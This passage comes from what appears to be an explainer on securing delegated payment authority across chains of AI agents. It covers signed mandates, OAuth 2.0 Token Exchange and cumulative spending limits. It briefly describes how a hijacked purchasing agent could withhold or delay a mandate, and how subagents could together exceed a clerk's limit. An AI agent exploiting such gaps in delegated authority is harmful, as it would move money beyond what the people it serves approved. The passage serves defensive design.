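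The payment agent doesn't have to rely on the two agents in between if they forward the clerk's signed mandate along with their own summaries. The payment software can then check the payee and the amount against the signed mandate. A thief who took over the purchasing agent could withhold the mandate or send it late, but couldn't put another account number in it.

Under OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a 2020 internet standard, a token can also name both the user and the agent now acting for that user, and list the agents that acted earlier. But the standard requires services to base their decisions only on the user and the current agent, so a service that follows it will not refuse a request just because a compromised agent appears earlier in the list.

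Authority should also narrow as it passes down the chain. The orchestrator may need to read every invoice, while the payment agent needs to pay only one. Comparing each token with the one above it isn't enough to enforce this. Suppose the clerk allows the orchestrator to spend €50,000, and the orchestrator gives each of five subagents a token with the same limit. No token exceeds the clerk's limit, but together the subagents could spend €250,000. To prevent this, the bank or the gateway has to keep a single running total of everything spent under the clerk's original approval.
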